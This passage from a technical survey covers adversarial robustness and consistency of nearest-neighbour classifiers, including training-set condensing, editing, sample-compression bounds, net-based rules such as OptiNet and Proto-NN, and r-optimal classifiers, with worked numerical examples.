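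Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also show that k-NN can fail if k grows only in proportion to log n. Their counterexample is again eta(x) = x on [0, 1], and the proof resembles the one for fixed k. For small Δ, a group of k neighbours near a point where eta = 1/2 − Δ has a positive majority with probability roughly exp(−2kΔ²), which equals n^(−2CΔ²) when k = C log n. The number of separate groups in a short interval is proportional to n, up to a logarithmic factor. So when 2CΔ² is below 1, the number of groups grows faster than the chance of a wrong majority shrinks, and wrong labels keep appearing.

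If k = 10 log n, which is 110 votes for n = 60,000, the same calculation shows that wrongly labelled locations persist as the training set grows wherever eta is between about 0.29 and 0.71. An adversary with a fixed radius of 0.05 can reach one of them from any input between about 0.24 and 0.76. In the limit, k-NN is robust on only about 47% of the data, compared with 90% for the Bayes classifier. Replacing the factor 10 with a larger constant narrows the range of eta where these locations persist but doesn't eliminate it.

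For kernel rules, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri similarly require the bandwidth to shrink slowly, in addition to requiring a kernel that decays fast enough. With a Gaussian kernel, the bandwidth must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n), so it can fall by no more than about 30% as the training set grows from a million to a trillion points. They prove only that this condition is sufficient.

They also ran a small experiment on circles in the plane, with 20% of the labels flipped. The astuteness of an exponential kernel rule approached 0.8, the best possible value. A kernel with polynomial decay stayed accurate but did not become robust. They used only three trials of 20 test points each, so this is a rough check on the theory.

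### The cost of many dimensions

The growth rates treat the dimension as fixed, but with real data it can matter more than n. For d = 784, n = 60,000, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the derivation gives k of about 432,000. A sharper count of the subsets that balls can cut out, (en/(d + 1))^(d+1), reduces this to about 210,000, still more than three times the size of the training set. With eta = 0.9, the sharper count gives about 13,000, over a fifth of the data. The neighbours would then be so far away that few inputs, if any, would be in a robust interior.

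Part of this is slack in the bound. When eta = 1 there is no noise and one vote is enough, but the formula still gives about 8,400. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for labels varying less when eta is close to 0 or 1.

But the dimension can really matter, at least if the adversary can move an input any distance. Suppose there are 785 training points in 784 dimensions, in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). For any subset we choose, some ball then contains exactly those points. If eta = 0.6, about 314 of the points are negative, so the adversary can find a location whose 600 nearest neighbours include all of them. The prediction there is negative even though 600 of the 785 training points voted. It is less clear how much of the factor d remains when the adversary has a small radius and n is much larger than d. The argument from separate groups of neighbours,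 as in the counterexample on the line, shows only that k must be at least about log n/(2Δ²) for small Δ. The sufficient number is d + 1 times larger.

Data with fewer effective dimensions can need fewer votes. If the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of dimension s, any ball intersects it in an s-dimensional ball, so d + 1 becomes s + 1 in the formula, even if the adversary moves inputs out of the subspace. With s = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, k is about 6,300. If the inputs lie on a curved surface, the error from distant neighbours in Jiang's result depends on the dimension of the surface, but the noise term still contains the full number of coordinates, so his bound on the number of votes does not improve.

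## How is a training set compressed, and what does that prove?

A 1-NN classifier stores every training example, and in high dimensions it has to compare each new input with essentially all of them. Since the late 1960s, researchers have looked for small subsets that can replace the full set. If 1-NN on a few of the training points labels the whole training set correctly, it will probably label most new inputs correctly too. But this guarantee covers only unperturbed inputs, and compression can move the decision boundary right up to the data without causing any mistakes on the training set.

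### Condensing

Hart (1968), in *The condensed nearest neighbor rule*, looked for a subset with which 1-NN gives every training point its own label. Researchers call this a consistent subset, which has nothing to do with the consistency of a learning rule. Hart's algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep the first training point.
2. Go through the other points in order. Classify each one by its nearest kept point, and keep it too if the label is wrong.
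3. Go through the discarded points again in the same way, and repeat until a full pass adds nothing.

The repeated passes are necessary because adding a point to the kept set can change the predicted label of one discarded earlier. The algorithm always stops, at worst after keeping the whole training set, and the kept points then classify every discarded point correctly.

Suppose the negative training points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the positive ones are at 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the algorithm reads them in that order. It keeps 0, then discards 1, 2 and 3 because their nearest kept point, 0, gives them the right label. It keeps 7 because 0 gives it the wrong label, then discards 8, 9 and 10. A second pass changes nothing, since the two kept points classify all eight correctly.

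But keeping only 0 and 7 moves the decision boundary from 5, halfway between 3 and 7, to 3.5. The robustness radius at 3 drops from 2 to 0.5, so an adversary with radius 1, who couldn't flip any of the eight training points before, can now flip the one at 3. If that point were at 3.4 instead, Hart's rule would keep the same two points, and the radius there would fall from 1.8 to 0.1. The rule checks which kept point is closer but not by how much, so the remaining radius can be arbitrarily small.

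The damage depends on the order in which the rule reads the points. On these eight points, it always keeps just the first negative and the first positive point it reads, because the midpoint of any such pair is between 3.5 and 6.5. Of the 16 possible pairs, only four (0 and 10, 1 and 9, 2 and 8, 3 and 7) leave the boundary at 5. If the order is random, compression moves the boundary three times out of four, which makes either 3 or 7 less robust.

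Hart's rule tends to keep the points near the class boundary and drop the interior ones, which is how condensing is usually described, but it doesn't always do so. In the example, it kept 0, the negative point farthest from the boundary, because it read that point first.

Gates (1972), in *The reduced nearest neighbor rule*, added a clean-up step. It starts from Hart's subset, deletes one kept point, and checks whether the rest still classify the whole training set correctly. If they don't, it puts the point back. It continues until no single deletion works. Suppose, for example, that the negative points are at 0 and 4, the positive points are at 6 and 10, and Hart's rule reads them in the order 0, 6, 4, 10. It keeps 0 and 6, which put the boundary at 3, so it must also keep 4. Now 0 is redundant, because 4 gives it the right label, and Gates's step removes it. In the eight-point example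 this step changes nothing, because deleting either of the two kept points would leave one class with no points.

### Editing

Condensing works badly when labels are wrong. Suppose we add a ninth training point at 1.5, mislabelled as positive, and Hart's rule processes it last. With only 0 and 7 kept so far, the new point is classified as negative, which contradicts its label, so the rule keeps it. On the next pass, the nearest kept point to both 1 and 2 is 1.5, so both are misclassified and kept too. The final set is 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 7, five of the nine points.

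Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, studied a procedure that deletes such points instead. It first compares each training point's label with the majority label of its k nearest neighbours among the other training points. It then deletes every point whose label disagrees, and 1-NN uses the rest. With k = 3, the neighbours of the point at 1.5 are all labelled negative, so the procedure deletes that point and keeps the other eight. Deleting this mislabelled point raises the robustness radius at 1 from 0.25 back to 4.

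Condensing discards points that agree with their neighbours, which makes the classifier faster to run. Editing discards points that disagree with their neighbours, which is supposed to make it more accurate. Kuncheva (1995) observes that many studies merge the two aims. In this example, editing first and then condensing, which is a sensible order, again leaves the subset of 0 and 7 and a radius of 0.5 at 3.

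Wilson also calculated how accurate 1-NN becomes after editing when the training set is very large. Let p be the probability of a positive label near x, and q the probability that the vote of k neighbours is positive. A positive point survives if its vote is positive, and a negative one if its vote is negative. The nearest surviving neighbour of x is therefore positive with probability

s = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)],

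and 1-NN errs with probability p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. For p = 0.7 and k = 3, q is 0.784 and s is 0.894, so the error is 34.2%. The Bayes classifier errs on 30% of examples, 3-NN without editing on 38.6%, and 1-NN without editing on 42%.

According to this formula, the error after editing with three neighbours is at most 1.149 times that of the Bayes classifier, compared with at most twice for ordinary 1-NN. With twenty neighbours the worst ratio is still 1.066, so Wilson doubted that using more than three was worthwhile. For two normal distributions four standard deviations apart, he estimated that it would take about 100,000 decisions to reliably tell the edited rule from the Bayes classifier.

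Tomek (1976) objected that Wilson's proof assumes independently chosen samples. Editing breaks this independence, because whether a point is kept depends on its neighbours. The figures for the edited rule are therefore best treated as approximations, and one can't simply apply the formula again to a second round of editing.

### Why a small subset predicts well

Suppose that N of the n training examples are enough to rebuild a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training set. For 1-NN, rebuilding just means storing the N points. The other n − N examples are not used in the rebuilding, so they can serve as a test set. However, the algorithm used all n examples to choose the subset, so it may have chosen one that happens to do well on this test.

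To deal with this, first fix N positions in the training set, say the first N, before seeing any data. The rebuilt classifier is then independent of the remaining examples. If its error on new data is more than ε, the probability that it classifies all of them correctly is at most

(1 − ε)^(n−N) ≤ e^(−ε(n−N)).

The number of ways to choose N positions out of n is at most (en/N)^N. The probability that any of these choices gives a classifier with error above ε that nevertheless passes its test is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, and so at most

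(en/N)^N · e^(−ε(n−N)).

The algorithm also chooses N, and there are at most n possible sizes, so we allow each size a failure probability of δ/n. Setting the expression equal to δ/n and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that can be rebuilt from N examples and makes no mistakes on the training set has an error of at most

[N ln(en/N) + ln(n/δ)] / (n − N).

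The argument applies to any method of choosing the subset and any data distribution, as long as the training examples are drawn independently from that distribution. *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* credits the idea to an unpublished 1986 manuscript by Littlestone and Warmuth, and to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, who discovered it independently.

For n = 10,000, N = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 5.8%. For N = 1,000 it is 37%, and once the subset contains more than about 15% of the training set, the bound exceeds 50%, the error rate of guessing by coin toss.

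If the rebuilt classifier makes some mistakes on the training set, the guarantee is much weaker. The version in *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* adds the share of mistakes, multiplied by n/(n − N), to the term

√( [(N + 2) ln n + ln(1/δ)] / (2(n − N)) ),

which is already 22% for n = 10,000, N = 100 and δ = 0.01. The authors mention a later refinement that moves smoothly between the two cases, so that a few mistakes cost less.

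Even under the strong version, a classifier can be fragile. Suppose that half of the inputs are negative and half are positive, spread evenly over [0, 3] and [7, 10] respectively. Hart's rule again always keeps exactly two points. With n = 10,000, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.33%, and the true error is 0. But if the two points are close to 0 and 7, the boundary is close to 3.5, and an adversary with radius 1.9 can change the prediction for every negative input above about 1.6, which is 23% of the data. A boundary at 5 would withstand every such attack. The same argument can bound the robust loss only if the subset also correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of the training points.

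### Nets

Neither Hart's nor Gates's algorithm guarantees a useful limit on the number of points it keeps. *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch, 2014) gave the first algorithm that does. With distances scaled so that the two most distant training points are 1 apart, the margin γ is the smallest distance between training points with different labels. The algorithm goes through the training set once and keeps each point that is at least γ away from every point already kept, which produces a γ-net.

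The subset is consistent. Every training point has a kept point less than γ away, since otherwise the algorithm would have kept that training point too. All points with the other label are at least γ away, so the nearest kept point has the right label.

The size of the net depends on how many points can be at least γ apart in a set of diameter 1. The doubling dimension, written ddim, measures this using only distances. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of balls of half the radius needed to cover any ball. On a line, two half-length intervals cover any interval, so the doubling dimension is 1. With D coordinates and the maximum-coordinate norm, balls are cubes, and 2^D half-size cubes cover any cube, so the doubling dimension is D. For Euclidean distance, it is at most proportional to D. Training points that lie along a line have a low doubling dimension even if each has 784 coordinates.

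We can cover the whole training set with one ball, replace it with half-size balls, and continue halving until the balls are too small to contain two points of the net. The number of balls is then an upper bound on the size of the net. Gottlieb and colleagues state the result as

N ≤ ⌈1/γ⌉^(ddim + 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

This limit doesn't depend on n. With γ = 0.1 and a doubling dimension of 2, the net has at most 1,000 points. For a million training points, the compression bound then guarantees an error below 0.8% (with δ = 0.01). With a doubling dimension of 10, the limit is 100 billion points, which is too large to be useful for any ordinary training set. Some exponential dependence on dimension seems unavoidable, because *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (2015) shows that, even with a margin, some distributions require a number of training examples exponential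 in a related measure of dimension.

Comparing every training point with every kept point takes time of order n². A faster version builds a coarse net and repeatedly halves its scale. At each scale, a new point only needs to be compared with kept points close to its nearest representative in the coarser net, and the doubling dimension limits the number of these points. The running time is of order n log(1/γ), multiplied by a factor exponential in the doubling dimension. γ doesn't have to be known in advance, because the algorithm can stop once no kept point has an oppositely labelled point within the current scale.

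In the eight-point example, the margin is 4 before rescaling. The algorithm keeps 0, skips 1, 2 and 3, keeps 7 and skips the rest. This is the same subset Hart's algorithm keeps, with the boundary at 3.5. The proof only ensures that the nearest kept point has the correct label, which is enough for accuracy but not for robustness.

A finer net guarantees a larger robustness radius. If every training point has a kept point with the same label within distance c, and points with different labels are at least m apart, the triangle-inequality certificate gives every training point a robustness radius of at least (m − c)/2. For c = 2, the algorithm keeps 0, 2, 7 and 9. The boundary is then at 4.5, and the radius at 3 is 1.5, above the guaranteed value of 1. Greater robustness requires keeping more points, since the upper limit on the size of the net grows as c shrinks.

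Nets are also very sensitive to wrong labels. The mislabelled point at 1.5 reduces the margin from 4 to 0.5, and the net then contains all nine points, whereas Hart's rule keeps five. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore let the algorithm delete some training points, accept mistakes on those, and build the net on the rest. Their method chooses how many to delete by minimising the error bound. Finding the best choice takes time of order n^4.376, but finding one within a factor of 4 of the best takes only about n² log n times the doubling dimension.

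All of this is for 1-NN. For larger k, k-NN can misclassify training points even when it uses the full training set. Gottlieb and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane, all at distance 1 from the origin. The positive points are directly above and below the origin, and the negative points are directly to its left and right. Each point's three nearest training points are itself and the two points of the other class, so 3-NN misclassifies all four points and no consistent subset exists.

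### How much smaller could the subset be?

A net can be much larger than necessary, but finding the smallest consistent subset is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every training set unless P = NP. One source of difficulty is that adding a point to a consistent subset can make it inconsistent. For example, if the negatives are at 0 and 4 and the positives are at 6 and 10, the subset {0, 10} is consistent because its boundary is at 5. Adding 6 moves the boundary to 3, so 4 gets the wrong label.

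Gottlieb and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately smallest subset is hard. For some families of training sets, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of

2^[(ddim · log(1/γ))^(1−o(1))]

of the smallest, where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0 as the problem grows. Ignoring the rounding, the limit on the size of a net is 2^[(ddim + 1) · log₂(1/γ)]. The exponents are nearly the same, so no efficient algorithm can have a much better guarantee in the worst case.

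The proof uses a construction in which keeping one wrong point forces us to keep a great many others. Take a grid and replace each grid point with a positive and a negative twin, half a grid step apart. Then add one distant positive point and one distant negative point, placed so that these two alone classify the whole grid correctly. The best solution is to keep only these two. If we keep a single point of the grid, its twin gets the wrong label, so we have to keep the twin as well. The next grid points are then equally far from both twins, which makes their label ambiguous, so we have to keep them too. This continues until we have kept the entire grid. Attaching such grids to chosen points controls how many extra points we have to keep along with each of them, and the proof uses these numbers to encode a labelling problem on graphs that is already known to be hard to approximate.

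This is a worst-case result, and a simple heuristic often shrinks the net a lot on real data. Gottlieb and colleagues go through the distance scales 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. At scale t, if a kept point p is at least 2t from every kept point with another label, they delete all other kept points within t − γ of p. Any training point that relied on a deleted point was within γ of it, so it is within t of p. It is also more than t from every kept point with another label, so p gives it the right label.

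### What the algorithms keep on real data

In 2014, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch tested the net and the heuristic on datasets from the public UCI repository and averaged the results over 500 trials. In the Covertype tasks, the classifier has to distinguish between two types of forest cover.

| Task | Training points | Share kept by the net | Share kept after the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
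| Skin Segmentation | 10,000 | 35.1% | 4.8% |
| Statlog Shuttle | 2,000 | 65.8% | 29.7% |
| Covertype, 1 or 4 | 2,000 | 35.9% | 17.7% |
| Covertype, 4 or 6 | 2,000 | 96.5% | 69.0% |
| Covertype, 4 or 7 | 2,000 | 4.4% | 3.4% |

Accuracy on test data barely changed, and the largest listed drop is 0.03, apparently in percentage points. The amount of compression varied widely, even between tasks from the same dataset. Telling cover type 4 from type 7 took a compressed set of 68 points on average, while telling type 4 from type 6 took 1,380.

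The 2018 version of the paper replaced these tests with a comparison that included Hart's rule. Each task was to tell one of the seven cover types from all the others, with 1,000 training examples on each side. Hart's rule kept far fewer points but was less accurate. For cover type 1 under Euclidean distance, it kept an average of 855 of the 2,000 points and was 73.8% accurate, compared with 76.2% for the full training set. The net matched the full set's accuracy but hardly compressed it, keeping 1,983 points.

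For cover type 4, Hart's rule kept 31 points, the net 1,585, and the net with the heuristic about 176. With δ = 0.01, the compression bound derived above guarantees an error of at most about 9% for Hart's subset and 34% for the reduced net, but gives no guarantee for the full net. These limits are only indicative because the experiment fixed the number of examples from each class. The actual errors were 0.70%, 0.59% and 0.58%, so the bound is very loose here and ranks the three subsets in the wrong order. Gottlieb and colleagues expected compression to improve accuracy on new data but report that it didn't. They did not test the subsets on perturbed inputs.

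## Can a compressed rule reach the best possible accuracy?

A compressed rule can reach the best possible accuracy, that of the Bayes classifier, if each kept point takes the majority label of the training points around it. 1-NN on the original labels generally falls short of this accuracy even with unlimited data. One compressed rule of this kind is consistent in every metric space where a consistent rule exists. But these theorems cover only unperturbed inputs. Robustness also depends on how many training points vote on each kept point's label, and the rules don't control that number.

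### Choosing a margin

1-NN doesn't reach the best possible accuracy because it copies the label of a single training point, even when that label is noisy. If every point has label 1 with probability 0.9 (eta = 0.9), 1-NN's error stays at 18%, against 10% for the Bayes classifier. Letting a fixed number of neighbours vote reduces the error but still leaves it above the Bayes error, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates with 100 neighbours. Condensing doesn't help either, because it reproduces the wrong labels too, whereas a Bayes-consistent version of 1-NN has to misclassify some of its training points.

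Kontorovich and Weiss (2014), in *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier*, let a margin γ decide which ones. For a given γ, their algorithm deletes the fewest training points that leave all remaining pairs with different labels at least γ apart. It then adds a penalty to the share of deleted points, and chooses the γ with the smallest sum. A large γ deletes many points, while a small γ lets noise survive and has a large penalty. The main term of the penalty is proportional to

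1/(γ · n^(1/(2(d+1)))),

where d is the doubling dimension. With d = 2, halving γ at the same penalty takes 64 times as much data.

Kontorovich and Weiss prove that this rule's error tends to the Bayes error with probability 1. They assume two classes, a bounded input space and a finite doubling dimension, but eta doesn't have to be smooth. The penalty is large enough that, in the limit, the true error doesn't exceed the sum that the algorithm minimises. That sum tends to the Bayes error because classifiers with a small enough margin come as close as desired to the Bayes classifier, and the penalty for any fixed margin γ vanishes as n grows.

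They also ran simulations on a spiral in the plane, along which eta rises and falls between 0 and 1 like a cosine wave. On this data the Bayes classifier misclassifies 18.2% of examples, and Cover and Hart's formula gives a limiting error of 25% for ordinary 1-NN. The margin rule did best when cross-validation chose γ. The version that used the penalty caught up at large sample sizes, although it relied on a greedy shortcut for the deletions.

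### Relabelling the kept points

With more than two classes, finding the fewest points to delete becomes NP-hard. Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss (2017), in *Nearest-Neighbor Sample Compression*, studied an algorithm that avoids this step by taking votes:

1. For every distance γ between two training points, build a γ-net of the training set.
2. Give each point of the net the most common label among the training points in its Voronoi cell.
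3. Compute a compression bound from the size of the net and the number of training mistakes, and keep the net with the lowest bound.

Suppose a training set has negative points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, positive points at 7, 8, 9 and 10, and a mislabelled positive point at 1.5. If the algorithm reads 1.5 first, a net with γ = 4 can consist of 1.5 and 7. With their original labels, these two prototypes would predict "positive" everywhere. But each prototype takes the majority label in its cell, and the cell of 1.5 contains four negative points and only one positive, so 1.5 becomes a negative prototype. The boundary is then at 4.25, and the only training mistake is the mislabelled point.

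A prototype's new label may differ from its label in the training set, so rebuilding the classifier can require two examples per prototype, one for the location and one for the label. For a net of N points, the compression size in the bound is therefore 2N examples.

Kontorovich and colleagues prove that this rule is consistent, again with probability 1, for any countable number of classes. Their theorem assumes a finite doubling dimension, and the proof also uses a bounded input space. For a small enough γ, a classifier that gave each cell its true majority label would have nearly the Bayes error. With γ fixed, the number of cells has a limit that doesn't depend on n, so with enough data the labels chosen by vote are almost as accurate as the true majority labels, and the error bound is close to the actual error. The algorithm picks the net with the lowest bound, so its error guarantee is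 at least as good.

This was the first consistency proof for an efficient compression algorithm for 1-NN. The proof doesn't apply to the earlier method of Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Nisnevitch, which deletes conflicting points before it builds a net. *Active Nearest-Neighbor Learning in Metric Spaces* (2016) conjectures that this method is also consistent.

### A tree on which k-NN fails

Kontorovich and colleagues also found a case where their rule succeeds but k-NN fails. It uses an infinite-dimensional space constructed by David Preiss, which can be pictured as a tree. Each junction at level k splits into (k + 1)! branches. Half of the inputs are junctions, all negative, and each level has half the total probability of the one before. The other half are endless paths through the tree, all positive and equally likely. A junction at level k is at distance 2^(−k) from every endless path through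 it, and two endless paths that separate at level k are twice that distance apart. The input determines the label, so the Bayes error is 0.

The ball of radius 2^(−10) around an endless path z contains the level-10 junction on z and the endless paths that follow z to level 11 or beyond. The junction is 11!/2^10, or about 39,000, times as probable as all these paths together. At level k the factor is (k + 1)!/2^k, which grows without limit. Negative inputs therefore increasingly dominate as the ball around a positive input shrinks. Kontorovich and colleagues apply a result of Cérou and Guyader to show that no k-NN rule with k/n tending to 0 is consistent here. This cannot happen in finite dimensions, because eta nearly always agrees with its average over small enough balls.

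A net groups the same inputs differently. Let γ = 2^(−10), and suppose the net contains the level-10 junction. Its cell then contains every endless path through the junction, along all 39,916,800 branches, whereas the small ball around z contained only the paths along one branch. Positive inputs in this cell are 512 times as probable as negative ones, so z gets the right label. If the net instead contains points further along the branches, they must be more than γ apart, so each branch has at most one. The junction falls into only one of their cells and can outweigh the positive inputs only in that cell.

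Kontorovich and colleagues prove that the average error of their rule tends to 0 on this distribution. The result depends on the spacing of the net, because they also construct partitions with equally small cells whose majority labels are wrong for every positive input. However, the example concerns behaviour in the limit. The tree has about 7 × 10^27 junctions at level 10, so no real sample would fill the cells at that scale.

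### Every space where learning is possible

In *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019) extended the result as far as it can go. A metric space is separable if it has a countable set of points that come arbitrarily close to every other point, as the fractions do on the number line. Their version of the algorithm, OptiNet, is consistent whenever each probability distribution on the space is concentrated on a separable part, even if the space is unbounded or has infinite dimension. They also prove that in any metric space that fails this condition, no learning rule is consistent for all distributions. Such spaces may not exist, and most set theorists believe that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether they do.

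In infinite dimensions, a net with fixed γ may keep growing as data arrive, so the earlier proof no longer applies. However, the net grows more slowly than the training set. Finitely many balls of radius below γ/2 cover, say, 99% of the distribution, and each contains at most one point of the net. The net therefore has at most a fixed number of points plus about 1% of n, and the same argument works for any smaller percentage.

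The compression bound also had to improve. The old bound contains a term of order m log n/(n − m), where m is the number of examples needed to rebuild the classifier. If m = n/log n, this term doesn't shrink to zero, even though m is a vanishing share of the data. Hanneke and colleagues solve this problem by replacing log n with log(n/m). OptiNet runs in time of order n², and it remains consistent if γ is chosen using a held-out half of the data instead of the bound.

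### Simpler rules and rates

Consistency does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence, and Hanneke and colleagues left the rate open. Györfi and Weiss (2020), in *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms*, first simplified the rule. Their Proto-NN uses m unlabelled inputs from a separate sample as prototypes, and the n labelled examples vote on the label of the cell they fall in. It is consistent in the same spaces as OptiNet if m grows without limit while m/n tends to 0. Proto-NN does not require a search for γ, whereas for OptiNet no sequence of γ values fixed in advance works for all distributions.

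Györfi and Weiss couldn't derive convergence rates for Proto-NN, but they did for a hybrid of Proto-NN and k-NN, which compresses the data to a number of prototypes of order n/k and matches the rates of k-NN. The hybrid's excess over the Bayes error falls like n^(−2/(d+2)) if eta changes at a limited speed, the probability that eta lies within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t, and the data fill d dimensions fairly evenly. Halving this excess takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in ten. Like k-NN, the hybrid isn't consistent in every space.

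*On Error and Compression Rates for Prototype Rules* (2022) bounds how many prototypes remain after further compression. The bound is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover a band around the decision boundary, plus the number of prototypes expected to remain outside that band. If few remain outside, the size of the compressed set depends mainly on the boundary and much less on the volume of the data.

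### When the votes also give robustness

These theorems are only about accuracy, so a rule can satisfy them without being robust. Cells with few votes fail in the same way as k-NN with a small fixed k. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], eta is 0.9, and 60,000 training points fall into 12,000 cells of five points each. About 103 cells then get the wrong label. An adversary with radius 0.05 can reach one of these cells from nearly every input, so astuteness is close to 0. With 50 points in each of 1,200 cells, the chance that any cell gets the wrong label is about one in a billion.

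More data doesn't necessarily remove the islands. Proto-NN with m = n/log log n meets the conditions for consistency, since the average number of votes per cell is log log n, which grows without limit. But it grows slowly, from 2.6 for a million training points to only 3.3 for a trillion. Islands therefore become ever more common in every interval, as they do with k-NN when k grows too slowly. Astuteness on this data then tends to 0 at every radius, while accuracy tends to 90%.

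Cells with many more votes are safe, by the argument that gave log n votes for k-NN. A net depends only on the training inputs, so once these are fixed, the cells are fixed and the labels are independent. Suppose there are M cells, and that in each one eta is at least 1/2 + Δ at all training points, or at most 1/2 − Δ at all of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, all M majority labels are right at once with probability at least 1 − δ if every cell contains at least

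ln(M/δ)/(2Δ²)

training points. OptiNet chooses γ after seeing the labels, so we have to count the cells of every candidate net, of which there are at most n³/2. For n = 60,000, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the requirement becomes 1,846 points per cell. We can apply it to only the cells that meet the condition on eta, which leaves out those on the decision boundary.

This number doesn't depend on the dimension. The corresponding number for k-NN with 784 coordinates was at least 210,000, because there the adversary can choose among neighbour sets, while here it can choose only among cells. The dimension still matters indirectly, since 60,000 training points can fill at most 32 cells with 1,846 points each. With so few cells in 784 dimensions, the cells would usually be too large for eta to stay on one side of 1/2 within each.

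Correct labels give robustness if the adversary can reach only cells with the same label. Let x be within γ of some training point, and therefore within 2γ of a prototype. After a move of at most r, the nearest prototype is at most r + 2γ away, and the training points that voted on its label are within γ of it. All the relevant votes therefore come from within

r + (r + 2γ) + γ = 2r + 3γ

of x. If eta is at least 1/2 + Δ at every training point in that range, and every cell within the adversary's reach is well filled, the prediction is "positive" everywhere within r of x. The negative case is the same.

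This conclusion is an inference from the construction, not part of the consistency theorems above. Its steps are standard, and part of it has a parallel in *On Error and Compression Rates for Prototype Rules*, where the proof uses the event that every prototype outside a band around the boundary has the Bayes classifier's label. However, the inference assumes well-filled cells, and choosing γ by an accuracy bound doesn't guarantee them.

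Suppose 100,000 training points lie evenly along a segment of length 1 in the plane, again with eta = 0.9, except for ten negative strays spaced evenly 0.06 above it. A net with γ = 0.011 has about 90 prototypes on the segment, each with roughly 1,100 votes. Each stray also becomes a prototype, with only its own vote. An adversary can move any input on the segment into a stray's cell with a perturbation of at most 0.051. The ten strays therefore reduce astuteness at radius 0.06 from 0.9 to practically 0.

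OptiNet's bound doesn't reflect this, because it depends only on the size of the net and the training error. With δ = 0.01, it is about 36% for this net, the same as for a net whose 100 cells each hold 1,000 points. The strays count as correctly classified. On this data alone, the bound would be lower for a much coarser net that absorbs them. But OptiNet uses one γ for the whole space, so if labels elsewhere change over short distances, a small γ can still give the lowest bound.

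Deleting every prototype with too few votes would remove these islands, because the locations in its cell would pass to neighbouring prototypes with more votes. Györfi and Weiss use a similar threshold when predicting numbers that may be arbitrarily large. Their rule outputs 0 in any cell with fewer than log n training points. Using a fixed default like this in a classifier would be a mistake, because sparse cells next to the data could then all get the wrong label, as empty cells do in a histogram.

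## What is the best any classifier can do against perturbation?

The Bayes classifier has the highest possible accuracy, but on some distributions an adversary can change its prediction at every input. The classifier with the highest astuteness at a given radius may have to be less accurate. As the training set grows, k-NN approaches a classifier that keeps the Bayes classifier's accuracy and extends its predictions to places without data, which in general is neither the Bayes classifier nor the most astute one. At a fixed radius, perturbation can add error that no amount of data removes. Nearest-neighbour rules on a suitably thinned training set can approach the lowest possible error under perturbation, but nobody has shown that any of them does so at the best possible rate.

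### When the Bayes classifier is the wrong target

In their 2020 paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe a distribution on which the Bayes classifier has no robustness at all. The inputs cover [0, 1] evenly, and

eta(x) = 1/2 + (1/2) · sin(4πx/r).

(The printed formula lacks the factor 1/2 before the sine, without which eta would leave the range from 0 to 1.) For r = 0.1, eta goes through 20 full cycles, so the Bayes classifier switches its prediction every 0.025. It is right on about 82% of examples, but an adversary with radius 0.1 can reach both predictions from every input, so the classifier's astuteness is 0. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has an accuracy and an astuteness of 0.5.

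No classifier beats the constant classifier here. A classifier that robustly predicts "positive" in one place and "negative" in another needs a gap of 0.2 between them. Each gap lowers astuteness by about 0.1, and placing its edges carefully recovers less than 0.02.

Wang and colleagues showed that k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes classifier is robust, provided k is large enough. The Bayes classifier is not robust anywhere on this distribution, so their guarantee covers no points.

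### The most astute classifier

Yang and colleagues worked out which classifier to aim for instead. For any classifier, let S+ be the set of inputs that it labels positive under every perturbation of size up to r, and let S− be the same for negative. A positive example counts towards astuteness if it lies in S+, and a negative example counts if it lies in S−. The two sets must be more than 2r apart, for the same reason as the classes in r-separated data.

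Conversely, any two regions more than 2r apart give a classifier that is robust on both. It predicts "positive" within r of the first region, "negative" within r of the second, and anything elsewhere. Finding the highest possible astuteness therefore means choosing S+ and S− to maximise

P(x in S+ and y is positive) + P(x in S− and y is negative),

subject to S+ and S− being more than 2r apart. (Yang and colleagues also allow exactly 2r, which only matters at the edges.) A classifier built from the best pair of regions is called r-optimal. At r = 0 the regions only have to be disjoint, and the solution is the Bayes classifier.

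Sometimes the r-optimal classifier gives up no accuracy. Suppose the inputs cover [0, 1] evenly and eta(x) = x. For small r, the best regions are the inputs below 1/2 − r and those above 1/2 + r, and the astuteness is

3/4 − r − r².

The Bayes classifier achieves this, so it is r-optimal. But once r exceeds about 0.207, the expression falls below 0.5, and a constant classifier has higher astuteness. The r-optimal classifier's accuracy then drops abruptly from 75% to 50%.

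When the data fall into separate groups, the loss can increase in steps. Suppose 10% of examples are at 0 and positive, 50% are at 2 and negative, and 40% are at 12 and positive. There is no label noise, so the Bayes classifier is always right.

| Radius | What the r-optimal classifier gets right | Its accuracy and astuteness | Highest astuteness with perfect accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All three groups | 1 | 1 |
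| 3 | The groups at 2 and 12 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | One class only | 0.5 | 0.4 |

At radius 3, no classifier can robustly give different labels to 0 and 2. The r-optimal classifier therefore mislabels the small group at 0 as negative, so it errs on 10% of examples whether or not they are attacked. Its astuteness is 0.9, while that of a perfectly accurate classifier is at most 0.4. The best perfectly accurate classifier errs on 60% of attacked examples and on no others, so the r-optimal classifier makes fewer mistakes only if the adversary attacks more than one input in six.

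### Keeping the Bayes classifier's accuracy

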